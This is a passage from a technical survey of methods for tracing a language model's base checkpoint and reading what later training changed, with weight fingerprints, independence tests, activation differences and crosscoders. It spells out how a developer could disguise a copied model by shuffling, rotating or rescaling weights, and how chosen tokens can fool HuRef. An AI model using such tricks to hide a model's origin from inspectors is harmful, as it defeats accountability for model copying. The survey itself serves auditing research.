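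Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, details of the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to senior employees' public profiles. It also said it had detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training.

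If accurate, this is strong evidence that the companies collected Claude's outputs. It is weaker evidence about how they trained any particular model, and outsiders can't check the logs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest and used the same post to argue for export controls. Watermarks couldn't have settled the question, because Anthropic began embedding them only in models released from August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues.

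One of the accusations also shows that distillation and RL can overlap. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model for RL by asking it to grade responses against rubrics. A model trained this way would be RL-trained in the narrow sense. Its training data wouldn't need to include any of Claude's text, so a watermark or a comparison of writing styles would be unlikely to reveal Claude's role.

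## Testing which base model a checkpoint descends from

Every comparison so far subtracts one checkpoint from another, so it depends on having the right starting checkpoint. Researchers can disagree about which checkpoint that is even when the models are open, as they did with the UniReason models. If the developer has a reason to mislead, an inspector can't rely on the developer's declared base.

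### Why unrelated models have unrelated weights

Before pretraining, a developer fills a model's matrices with random numbers. What each hidden unit ends up doing depends on those numbers. Two companies that trained the same architecture on the same text would therefore get models that behave alike but have unrelated weights. The cosine similarity between two unrelated 4,096 × 4,096 matrices typically has a magnitude of about 0.00024.

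Tong and colleagues report in *SeedPrints* that a model's random initialization also leaves detectable traces, which let them tell which seed it started from at every stage of training, including after large-scale pretraining and later adaptation.

If nobody has tried to disguise a model, counting the weights it shares with a candidate base model is often enough to test whether it descends from that base. When the weights of two unrelated bf16 matrices follow bell curves of similar width centered on zero, only about 0.09% of the weights in matching positions will be identical by chance. In the surveys described earlier, RL left 36% to 92% of weights identical to those of the starting checkpoint. Even the SFT model that had changed most kept 0.6%, nearly seven times the chance level, and a difference of that size over billions of weights can't be due to chance.

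The count fails as soon as someone rearranges the weights. Many language models have gated feed-forward blocks, which compute

$$f(x)=D\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot Ux\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed function applied to each number. Each hidden unit has one row in $G$, one row in $U$ and one column in $D$. Moving all three to a new position doesn't change the output. Someone could copy a model, shuffle the thousands of hidden units in each layer and publish a model that behaves the same but has a cosine near zero with the original in these matrices. The rotation of attention heads described earlier would have a similar effect. So would rescaling, since doubling a row of $U$ and halving the matching column of $D$ also cancels out.

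Cosine similarity can also be high for unrelated models. For example, layer normalization weights are often close to 1, and two unrelated sets with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

### Scores that ignore rearrangement

One solution is to compare products in which the rearrangements cancel. *HuRef*, a method that Zeng, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, combines a model's token vectors $E$ with its weights. One such product is

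$$E\,W_QW_K^{\top}E^{\top},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are a layer's query and key matrices. As in the rotation experiment, rotating both matrices by the same $R$ changes nothing. Reordering the coordinates of the token vectors cancels in the same way if the weights follow the new order. HuRef relies on the observation that the direction of a model's parameters hardly changes after pretraining has converged, even through SFT and RL from human feedback. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), the method also turns the result into an image that people can compare by eye.

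HuRef can report a false match if the tokens it uses are chosen to produce one. In *SELF* (2025), Zhang and Zheng searched for such tokens and got HuRef to report a close match between two unrelated models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, without changing either. An inspector could prevent this by fixing the tokens before seeing the models. Evasion is harder to prevent, because some changes to the weights can hide a real copy from HuRef.

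Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use a much simpler measure. They compute the standard deviation $s_l$ of an attention matrix in every layer $l$ and correlate the sequences from two models:

$$S=\mathrm{Corr}\big((s_1^{A},\dots,s_L^{A}),\,(s_1^{B},\dots,s_L^{B})\big).$$

Shuffling weights doesn't change their standard deviation, and rotating them hardly changes it, but rescaling them does. A developer could double the value matrix in one layer, halve the one in the next and compensate in the output matrices. The model would behave as before, but the sequence of standard deviations across its value matrices could follow almost any pattern.

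*AWM*, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), first works out which parts of the two models correspond, by solving an assignment problem. It then compares the aligned matrices by centered kernel alignment (CKA). For matrices $X$ and $Y$ with centered columns, this is the cosine similarity of $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$:

$$\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F\,\|YY^{\top}\|_F}.$$

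CKA doesn't change if someone rotates the columns of either matrix or multiplies the whole matrix by a constant. But it depends on the order of the rows, so the rows have to be aligned first.

Chen and colleagues introduce a score called Trace. For each matrix, they compute $\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. They call this spectral energy, but it is the Frobenius norm, which can be computed without singular values. They then correlate the values across layers, as Yoon and colleagues do. For a matrix with $m$ rows, $n$ columns and a mean near zero, the norm is about $\sqrt{mn}$ times the standard deviation. Since correlation ignores constant factors, Trace and the measure by Yoon and colleagues should give almost the same result for any one type of matrix. Trace also covers the feed-forward matrices, so most of the difference between the two scores must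 come from which matrices they include and how they combine them.

The table gives the extreme scores from the main comparison by Chen and colleagues.

| Measure | Highest score among 27 unrelated pairs | Highest score among 10 pairs of different sizes from one series | Lowest score among 20 pairs with a shared base |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | 0.385 | Not applicable | 0.996 |
| Standard deviations (Yoon and colleagues) | 0.956 | 0.986 | 0.997 |
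| AWM | 0.008 | 0.667 | 0.997 |
| Trace | 0.622 | 0.930 | 0.997 |

Every measure separates pairs of models that share a base from pairs that don't. The pairs with a shared base include models trained by PPO and GRPO, so a model's origin still seems detectable after RL. The gap between related and unrelated models is widest with AWM and narrowest with the standard deviations.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless count AWM as weak because it can't tell unrelated models from models of different sizes in one series. Its area under the ROC curve on this task was 0.256, worse than guessing, compared with 0.850 for Trace. This is hardly a defect for an inspector. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B may share a training recipe, but if Alibaba trained them separately, neither is the other's base, and AWM's score of 0.002 is correct. Trace measures resemblance as well as descent, and it gave pairs of Qwen2.5 and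 Qwen3 models scores from 0.310 to 0.588.

The evidence is also weaker than the paper's total of over 110 pairs suggests, because only 57 pairs are distinct. The researchers made the rest by adding slight noise to the weights in those pairs. The 27 unrelated pairs come from only eight models. If the test's errors depend on the model, eight cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 31%, by the formula used earlier.

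The scores for the noisy copies suggest a mistake in some of the Trace calculations. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001, which should increase the norm of a typical matrix by about 0.001%. Chen and colleagues describe Trace as stable under noise, yet the Trace score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B fell from 0.617 to 0.029, while the standard-deviation score stayed at 0.566. The Trace score for Mistral-7B and Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, fell from 0.868 to 0.426.

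### A test with a known false-alarm rate

Deciding whether two models are related from a similarity score requires a cut-off, which depends on which unrelated models the researchers compared. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, avoid this by calculating how often chance alone would produce a given result. (This Stanford group is not the one behind the Three-Gate Theory.) Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights, so training on the same data or distilling from the other model's outputs doesn't count as dependence.

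The test makes use of the symmetry that defeats cosine similarity. Hidden units start out in random order, and common optimizers such as Adam treat every position alike. Any shuffled version of model A is therefore exactly as likely a result of A's training as the real one. If model B is unrelated to A, it should resemble the real A no more than it resembles the shuffled versions. The shuffled versions play the part of the decoy keys in the watermark test. For a similarity measure $\phi$ and $T$ random shuffles $\pi_t$,

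$$p=\frac{1+\#\{t:\phi(\pi_t(A),B)\ge\phi(A,B)\}}{T+1}.$$

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. An inspector who used 0.01 as the cut-off to compare a model with 141 unrelated ones would expect one or two false alarms.

To get smaller p-values, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues match each hidden unit of A with the most similar one in B, using each unit once. They then check whether the matched units are in the same positions. If $\pi(i)$ is the position in B of the unit matched with unit $i$ in A, and there are $h$ units, the rank correlation is

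$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

Suppose a layer has five hidden units, and the matching assigns units 1, 2 and 3 to the same positions but swaps 4 and 5. The correlation is then $r=1-12/120=0.9$. Of the 120 possible orders, only the unchanged order and the four that swap two neighbours give a correlation of at least 0.9, so $p=5/120\approx0.042$.

Fisher's method combines the p-values from several layers. With two layers at 0.042 each, the combined value is

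$$p_1p_2\,\big(1-\ln(p_1p_2)\big)\approx0.013,$$

and with 32 such layers it would be about $2\times10^{-16}$. Real layers have thousands of units, so related models usually give values too small for a 64-bit number to hold, below about $10^{-308}$.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues ran this test on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. Comparing Llama 2 with each of four unrelated models gave weight-based p-values from 0.16 to 0.60.

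Another check used two OLMo models trained on the same data with the same recipe, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. This check matters because two such models are as similar as unrelated models can be. Four versions of the test, each run at four points in training, gave sixteen p-values ranging from 0.027 to 0.93. One was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

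The test's guarantee covers false alarms but not misses. It requires assumptions about how only one of the two models was trained, so an inspector can shuffle the hidden units of a trusted base model and assume nothing about the suspect model. But if the suspect model's developer shuffled its hidden units before release, the test will probably miss a real link between the models.

A second version handles shuffling by matching the units twice, once by the activations from $G$ and once by the activations from $U$, and checking whether the two matchings agree. In a disguised copy, the true partner of unit 7 may be in position 5,012, but both matchings should find it there. In unrelated models, the two matchings should agree only by chance. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues can't prove that this version gives valid p-values, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between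 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be.

To imitate someone determined to hide a model's origin, the researchers replaced the feed-forward blocks of Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, one at a time. They made each new block twice as wide, started it from random weights and trained it to reproduce the old block's outputs. The test still detected the connection to Llama 2 every time. They didn't try replacing every block at once, or retraining the attention matrices as well.

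### Pruning, quantization and merging

Developers often alter a model before release. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, pruning removes weights or whole layers, and merging averages the weights of several models. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes weight-based fingerprints as typically weak after distillation or merging unless they were designed to handle those changes. Fingerprints have done better in recent tests, though researchers mostly tested merges of models that share a base.

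He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, reduce a whole model to eight numbers. They take the 128 largest singular values of the matrix $G$ in each layer, divide them by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and compute

$$f=\exp\Big(-\sum_ip_i\log p_i\Big).$$

The result is 128 if all the directions are equally strong and 1 if a single direction dominates. The method then averages $f$ over each of eight groups of neighbouring layers and computes the squared correlation between two models' eight averages. Because each group covers a share of the model's depth, the method can compare models with different numbers of layers.

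Subspace alignment is the rotation score that Chen and colleagues used to compare PPO with DPO. It averages the cosines of the three largest angles in each of the three worst layers. The table compares these scores with Trace and with refusal vectors, a method described below.

| Change to the model | Eight-number spectrum (He and colleagues) | Trace | Refusal vectors | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
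| Fine-tuning | 0.97–1.00 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.68–0.93 | 0.18–0.99 |
| Quantization | 0.91–0.93 | 1.000 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.95 at 8 bits, 0.36 at 4 bits |
| Pruning | 0.92–1.00 | 1.000 | 0.29–0.34 | 0.68 with 20% removed |
| Merging | – | 1.000 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.97 |
| Distillation from R1 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.53–0.63 | 0.40 |
| Highest for unrelated models | 0.23 | 0.62 | below 0.1 | – |

The columns come from different models, so the rows are only roughly comparable. For refusal vectors, the pruning and distillation figures compare the altered model with four other descendants of the same Llama model, because the paper gives no figure for the base.

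The score from He and colleagues stayed high after six of Mistral's 32 layers were removed. But eight numbers can't hold much information about a model. If $f$ rises steadily with depth in two unrelated models, their squared correlation will be close to 1. None of the 14 unrelated pairs in the main comparison behaved that way, though a larger set might include some that do.

Subspace alignment is a poor test of descent because it is sensitive to other changes. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered the score to 0.36, slightly below the 0.40 for a model that DeepSeek distilled on R1's outputs. An inspector with a 4-bit file could easily mistake the effect of quantization for that of heavy training.

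The matching test by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues still works after a model has been pruned, and it can identify which parts survived. Meta says it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared all 32 blocks of the larger model with all 28 of the smaller one, or 896 pairs, and counted a p-value below 0.0001 as a match. Chance should produce about 0.09 false matches at that threshold. The matches showed which blocks Meta had probably kept. Within the first block, the 8,192 units Meta kept seem to come from all over the original 14,336.

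The same approach can identify shared parts in a hybrid model. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a different architecture from Mistral-7B, but based on the tests, the two probably share their token vectors and some attention matrices. A model may therefore have more than one base, and an inspector may need to compare some layers with one checkpoint and other layers with a different one, or may have no suitable checkpoint for those other layers.

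### Activations and outputs

An assessor who can run a model and read its internal activations, but can't download its weights, can use *REEF*. This method feeds the same text to two models and compares their activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). The models can have different widths, since CKA needs only the same inputs. However, unrelated models may represent the same text in similar ways, so a high score is less conclusive than matching weights.

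Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the way a model reacts to harmful requests. They average the activations $z_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ over a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones:

$$r_\ell=\frac{\bar z_\ell^{\,\mathrm{harmful}}-\bar z_\ell^{\,\mathrm{harmless}}}{\big\|\bar z_\ell^{\,\mathrm{harmful}}-\bar z_\ell^{\,\mathrm{harmless}}\big\|_2}.$$

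The fingerprint is the average of these vectors over the middle layers, and about 500 prompts are enough to make it stable. Despite the paper's title, the method needs the model's activations and not just its behaviour.

Xu and Sheng tested 76 popular models descended from six base families and assigned every one to the right family. The set included quantized models, LoRA adapters, SFT models and merges, but had no separate category for RL. Two models altered to stop refusing requests still scored about 0.5 against their originals. Eight independently trained models had cosines near zero with one another, so Xu and Sheng suggest rejecting any match below 0.2.

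Those cosines are probably near zero mostly because unrelated models number their internal coordinates differently. This makes almost any direction from one model nearly orthogonal to a direction from the other, whether or not the directions relate to refusals. A developer could therefore easily defeat the method by reordering the internal coordinates throughout the model, which would leave its refusals unchanged but reduce the cosine with the original to about zero.

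Outputs alone give weaker evidence of descent. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues measured how much two models' next-token probabilities differ. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, differed from Llama 2 more than the original Llama and an unrelated model called Amber did, even though both of those started from different random weights. Xu and Sheng also tested two methods in which the owner plants a secret question and answer in the model before release. These methods recovered the planted answer in only 52% and 58% of 48 cases, while HuRef, REEF and Xu and Sheng's own method were right every time.

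If a developer shuffled its pretraining data and recorded the order, anyone with the record can query a suspect model to test whether it descends from the developer's model, and the test gives a proper p-value. Models tend to remember recent texts better, so a descendant should find texts from late in pretraining slightly easier to predict. In an unrelated model, any correlation between a text's position and its loss would be due to chance, and shuffling the record many times shows how large a chance correlation can get. Chen and colleagues cite a test by Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) that takes this approach. It requires token probabilities from the suspect model and the developer's record, which few companies publish.

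### Miqu and Pangu

In 2024, someone leaked a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral under the name Miqu. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared its weights with those of Llama 2 70B and showed that the two models have a common origin. The p-value was too small for the computer to represent. The same test gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 for Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, which have the same architecture.

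In the other case, Yoon and colleagues, writing as the "Honest AGI Community", accused Huawei in July 2025 of making its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. They alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. Their evidence was the correlation between the two models' layer-wise standard deviations.

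The later comparison by Chen and colleagues shows how weak this kind of evidence can be. Their plots use a cut-off of 0.92, and five of their 27 unrelated pairs score above it. Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B, from two different companies, reach 0.956. A high correlation could mean only that two companies chose similar architectures and training settings. It can't establish copying unless it is well above what unrelated models reach, and those unrelated models should include other mixtures of experts.

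A better test is possible because Yoon and colleagues had access to the weights. If Huawei upcycled Qwen's feed-forward blocks, the hidden units in Pangu's experts should match units in Qwen's layers, and the matchings by $G$ and by $U$ should agree. This method has already worked on models of different widths. A clear match would be far stronger evidence than the correlation. No match would count against the claim, but Huawei could still have copied the attention matrices alone.

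### Choosing among relatives

An inspector who has found the right family still has to identify which checkpoint to subtract. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a model's parent from its sibling. The scores have the same limitation. He and colleagues give DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model a score of 0.985 against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the inspector subtracted the Instruct model, the difference would reflect Alibaba's training as well as DeepSeek's.

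The distance between weights can help to choose between relatives. Suppose a developer took a released Instruct model and trained it further. If $\Delta_1$ is the update that produced the Instruct model from its base and $\Delta_2$ is the new one, the final model is at a distance $\|\Delta_2\|$ from the Instruct model. When the two updates are nearly orthogonal, its distance from the base is

$$\|\Delta_1+\Delta_2\|\approx\sqrt{\|\Delta_1\|^2+\|\Delta_2\|^2},$$

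which is always larger. With updates of length 3 and 4, the distances are 4 and 5. The nearest candidate is therefore the best guess, although the true starting point may be a checkpoint that nobody has released.

The count of identical weights can settle the disagreement over UniReason. *The Path Not Taken* found that 68.3% of the RL version's weights were identical to those of Qwen3-14B-Base. Chen and colleagues found that its top directions aligned poorly with those of Qwen3-14B (0.356). If RL had started from Qwen3-14B, the model should be close to it and would be very unlikely to share so many weights with Qwen3-14B-Base. Qwen3-14B-Base is therefore much more likely to be the starting point.

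## Comparing internal activations before and after training

Once an inspector has the right starting checkpoint, subtracting the weights shows how much each matrix changed but very little about what the model learned. Activations can help with that. As a language model reads a text, every layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, and the next layer works from that list. These numbers are the model's activations. The inspector runs both checkpoints on the same text and subtracts:

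$$\delta_{\ell,j}=h^{\mathrm{after}}_{\ell,j}-h^{\mathrm{before}}_{\ell,j},$$

where $h_{\ell,j}$ is the activation vector of layer $\ell$ at token $j$. Averaging $\delta$ over thousands of texts removes most of what is peculiar to any one of them and leaves the shift that training added everywhere.

The internal coordinates of a model and its base are normally in the same order. If the developer reordered them to disguise the model, the inspector would have to restore the original order before subtracting one model's activations from the other's.

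### How far the activations move

The simplest measurement is how much the activations changed. Tsatsos ran four base models and their successors on XSTest, a set of 450 short prompts, some of which are harmful while others only sound harmful. A preliminary run also included models that SimpleRL-Zoo had trained from the same bases by RL alone. The average cosine similarity between a prompt's activations in the RL model and in the base was at least 0.9998, an angle of at most about 1 degree. For DeepSeek's distilled models, it was between 0.79 and 0.96, or 38 to 16 degrees.

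Tsatsos warns that these checkpoints can't support conclusions about RL in general, and left them out of the main study. The records of the preliminary run are also less complete, and don't show which SimpleRL-Zoo release it used for one of the four base models.

The choice of text is another reason for caution. SimpleRL-Zoo trained its models on mathematics problems, but XSTest contains none. The measurement also covered only the last eight tokens of each prompt, before the model had written anything, whereas RL trains the model on what it writes. The two models might differ much more halfway through a long solution.

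Even if the result held everywhere, it would mostly reflect the size of the update. Changing a matrix by $\Delta W$ shifts its output on an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$, so small updates tend to produce small shifts whatever the training method. The DPO stage of Olmo 3 Think used a tiny learning rate, so it would probably also leave activations almost unchanged.

A test that treated near-identical activations as a sign of RL would also miss many RL-trained models, because most of them went through SFT first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by SFT and RL from human feedback. Tsatsos found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated 24 degrees from the base in this model and 35 degrees in DeepSeek's distilled version of the same base. These angles are weak evidence of what either model learned about harm. Under distillation, 38 control directions built from unrelated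 labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

### Reading the subject of training from unrelated text

The direction of the average difference can reveal more than its size. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the middle layer's activation differences across 10,000 web texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. To interpret an average difference, they passed it through the model's output matrix to see which tokens it would make more likely. They also inserted it into a short prompt of repeated words and recorded how the model continued. Finally, they steered the model by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while it answered ordinary questions.

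For a model trained on documents full of false baking tips, "culinary" was among the top tokens. When a model trained on risky financial advice was steered in this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

The researchers tested 33 such models. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The researchers gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models. This agent identified the broad subject of training for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent also got many of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

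Most of the 33 models were trained with LoRA, but training every weight on three of the false-fact datasets left slightly stronger traces. The finding therefore differs from subliminal learning, which may depend on LoRA.

The inspector may not need the checkpoint from just before the narrow training. In a test with five sets of false facts, the researchers compared the final model with the original base, so the difference also included all of the developer's chat training. The agent did about as well as before. In counts of changed weights, however, a large SFT stage can hide whatever came after it.

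These findings apply to deliberately narrow training. The researchers found weaker traces in models adapted to a somewhat broader field, and minimal traces or none after ordinary chat training. They think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favoring cakes whatever the input. To test this, they reset the activations along the difference direction to the base model's values. The loss on the training documents rose in all three models they tried, while the loss on unrelated text fell in two of them.

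Mixing in other data, which developers may do for ordinary reasons, removes most of the evidence this method looks for. Adding one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the rough topic. The main test also included only narrowly trained models, so 91% is a hit rate, and the false alarm rate is unknown.

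All 33 models learned from fixed text. RL may well leave weaker traces, because features shared by all of a model's own responses tend to cancel out of the update. Every response to a mathematics problem is about mathematics, so the update does not push the model toward mathematics in general. If this argument is right, an inspector might find no trace of mathematics in a model trained on it with RL for months. Olmo 3's single-task zero-RL models would be a good test of this.

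### Crosscoders

An average difference gives one direction for each token position. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, breaks the activations of both models into thousands of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. It is a small network trained on both models' activations for the same text. For each input $x$, it gives every feature $k$ a strength $f_k(x)\ge 0$, which is zero for most features, and uses these strengths to rebuild both sets of activations:

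$$h^{\mathrm{before}}(x)\approx b^{\mathrm{before}}+\sum_k f_k(x)\,d_k^{\mathrm{before}},\qquad h^{\mathrm{after}}(x)\approx b^{\mathrm{after}}+\sum_k f_k(x)\,d_k^{\mathrm{after}}.$$

The strengths are common to both models, but each model has its own direction $d_k$ for every feature. If $d_k^{\mathrm{before}}$ has almost no length, the feature seems to exist only in the trained model. The usual score is

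$$\Delta_k=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_k^{\mathrm{after}}\|-\|d_k^{\mathrm{before}}\|}{\max(\|d_k^{\mathrm{after}}\|,\|d_k^{\mathrm{before}}\|)}\right),$$

which is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and 1 for one that appears to be new.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these "new" features were already in the base model. The fault lies in the penalty that keeps most strengths at zero,

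$$\mu\sum_k f_k(x)\left(\|d_k^{\mathrm{before}}\|+\|d_k^{\mathrm{after}}\|\right).$$

Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 0.2 to the base model's activations and one of length 1.0 to the trained model's, with $\mu=0.3$ and the feature's strength fixed at 1. If the rest of the loss is half the squared error, the loss is lowest when each learned length is the true length minus 0.3, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore learns lengths of 0 for the base model and 0.7 for the trained model, so $\Delta_k=1$ and the concept looks new.

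The penalty also doesn't favor storing a shared concept as one feature rather than two. A single feature with length 1 in both models adds $2\mu$ to the penalty, and so do two separate features, one for each model. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a feature supposedly unique to the base model pointed almost the same way as one supposedly unique to the chat model. In some pairs, the two features were active on quite different text, so not every pair was a duplicate.

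Their first correction checks each apparently new feature against the base model's activations. For either model, they find the multiple of the feature that fits best,

$$\beta_k=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\left\|\beta f_k(x_i)\,d_k^{\mathrm{after}}-h(x_i)\right\|^2,$$

and divide the base model's value by the trained model's. The ratio is near 0 for a feature that is really new and near 1 for one that was equally present before. The second correction, called BatchTopK, changes how the crosscoder trains. It drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text, so storing one concept twice wastes a place.

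The table gives the number of apparently new features under each kind of training. The number in brackets is how many of them had a ratio above 0.6 and were therefore false.

| Starting model | Later training | With the penalty | With BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Chat training | 3,176 (2,132) | 134 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat training | 2,442 (1,210) | 97 (13) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Chat training | 1,844 (1,071) | 17 (2) |
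| Gemma 2 2B chat model | Medical fine-tuning | 246 (235) | 0 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B | RL (ProRL) | 59 (58) | 0 |

The last row matters most here because its two checkpoints differ only by RL training. An inspector using the older method would have reported 59 features created by RL, 58 of them falsely. The corrected method found none. Even with a looser standard, only two features had a ratio below 0.4, compared with 55 after the medical fine-tuning and 979 after Gemma's chat training. Yet ProRL had changed more than 60% of the stored weights.

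A lack of new features does not by itself show that a model was trained by RL, because the medical model had none by the main criterion either. ProRL also started from a model that had already learned long reasoning from R1's outputs, so the relevant features may have been there before RL began. The comparison covers only one pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models.

A crosscoder can also miss real changes. Because both models share the same feature strengths, it has no good way to record that the trained model uses an old concept in new situations. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a newly learned feature from an existing one that has become active on different text.

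Researchers who trained a crosscoder on Gemma's base and chat models also tested how much it leaves out. They ran the base model's activations through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far the output probabilities were from the chat model's own. Adding what the crosscoder had captured to the base activations reduced this divergence by 59% over full responses. Adding only what it had failed to reconstruct instead reduced the divergence slightly more.

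### Reasoning built on features already in the base

Reasoning models often stop, write "Wait" and try another approach. Venhoff and colleagues had shown in 2025 that steering can control this backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether the direction responsible already exists before reasoning training. They took 300 reasoning texts written by DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B model and computed

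$$v=\bar h_{\text{before backtracking}}-\bar h_{\text{overall}},$$

where the first average covers tokens about 8 to 13 places before the model changed course. They did this once with the distilled model's activations and once by running the same texts through the original Llama.

The steering vectors from the original Llama and the distilled model had a cosine similarity of 0.74. The original Llama's vector made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as the distilled model's own vector did, although it doesn't directly raise the probability of such words. Neither vector made the original Llama backtrack. So the base model already represented something relevant, and later training connected it to a new behaviour. A steering vector therefore can't always produce a trained skill in the base model, which may lack the mechanism that responds to it.

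The direction only partly explains the backtracking. It was active through much of the text, including places where the model didn't backtrack, and adding random noise also increased backtracking somewhat. Ward and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof from a single model. The more basic problem for an inspector is that this distilled model had no RL stage, so if it reuses its base's features, such reuse can't be a sign of RL.

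Distillation also preserves features that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Tsatsos trained a simple classifier on the base models' activations and applied it unchanged to the distilled models. On XSTest, the chance that it scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one fell by at most 1.1 percentage points, even though the direction separating the two had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees.

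The best evidence of reuse here for RL itself is behavioural. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used SFT to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve artificial arithmetic puzzles in two ways, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each SFT example used one of the two methods at random, and the model solved about 80% of short puzzles. GRPO on longer puzzles raised its accuracy to at least 95%, mainly because the model learned which method suited which puzzle. Models taught only one method levelled off at about 60% (forwards) or 50% (backwards), and no new method appeared.

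If RL works the same way on larger models, a search for new features will probably find none. It would make more sense to look for old features that have become active at different times, using text from the tasks that RL might have covered. But such a change would not be unique to RL either. Tsatsos cites work by Galichin and colleagues (2026) in which the base model's features stayed relevant in chat models but were active in different patterns.

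### Letting the weight difference choose the text

All these comparisons depend on which text the inspector runs. The singular vectors of the weight difference, used earlier to measure its rank, can help to choose. For one matrix with input $x$,

$$W_+x-W_0x=\Delta W x=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}x)\,u_i.$$

Training most affected the inputs that line up with $v_1$, the input direction of the largest singular value. An inspector can run a large collection of text through the model, rank the passages by the size of $v_1^{\top}x$ and read the ones at the top. If they are mostly tool calls, the update acts most strongly on tool calls. An inspector can also monitor this value while the model is in use, because an unusually high value means that the input has reached a part of the model that training changed a lot.

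This method works best when a few directions dominate. In the earlier example, with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 0.5, an input along $v_1$ changes the output 20 times as much as an input of the same length along any of the other directions. If the singular values are all similar, the choice of $v_1$ is close to arbitrary. The rank-one results of Cai and colleagues suggest that the method may suit RL updates well. However, it can't identify who wrote the training text or what scored it. If the inspector has only the base and final models, a large SFT stage will probably determine the top directions.

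### Tool use and the training method

Activation comparisons are more likely to reveal which tasks a model was trained on than which training method was used. In Gemma's chat model, about 40% of the new features were mostly active on the tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's. If an inspector similarly found features that respond to the markers around tool calls, they would be evidence that the model had trained on tool use. But Olmo 3's Instruct model, which learned tool use mostly by imitation, would probably have them too.

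Even inferring training on tool use is less reliable for an ordinary release than the results on narrow models suggest. Developers usually mix agentic tasks with mathematics, code and conversation, and mixing training data weakened the traces of false facts. An inspector who suspects training on tools should therefore compare the checkpoints on transcripts of tool use. Any difference could still come from general changes in style or format, so the comparison needs a control model that had similar chat training but no training on tools.

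There is one hint that activations could also help identify the training method. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that the way a model computes refusals depends on how it was post-trained, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. This would help an inspector only if the difference remains when the methods use the same data and learning rate. An equivalent test for agents would be to train two copies of one checkpoint on the same tool tasks, one by RL and the other by SFT on successful recordings from a different model. Their activations would then be compared at the point where both sets of weights had moved the same distance.

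## Behavioural signs of reinforcement learning and of agentic skill

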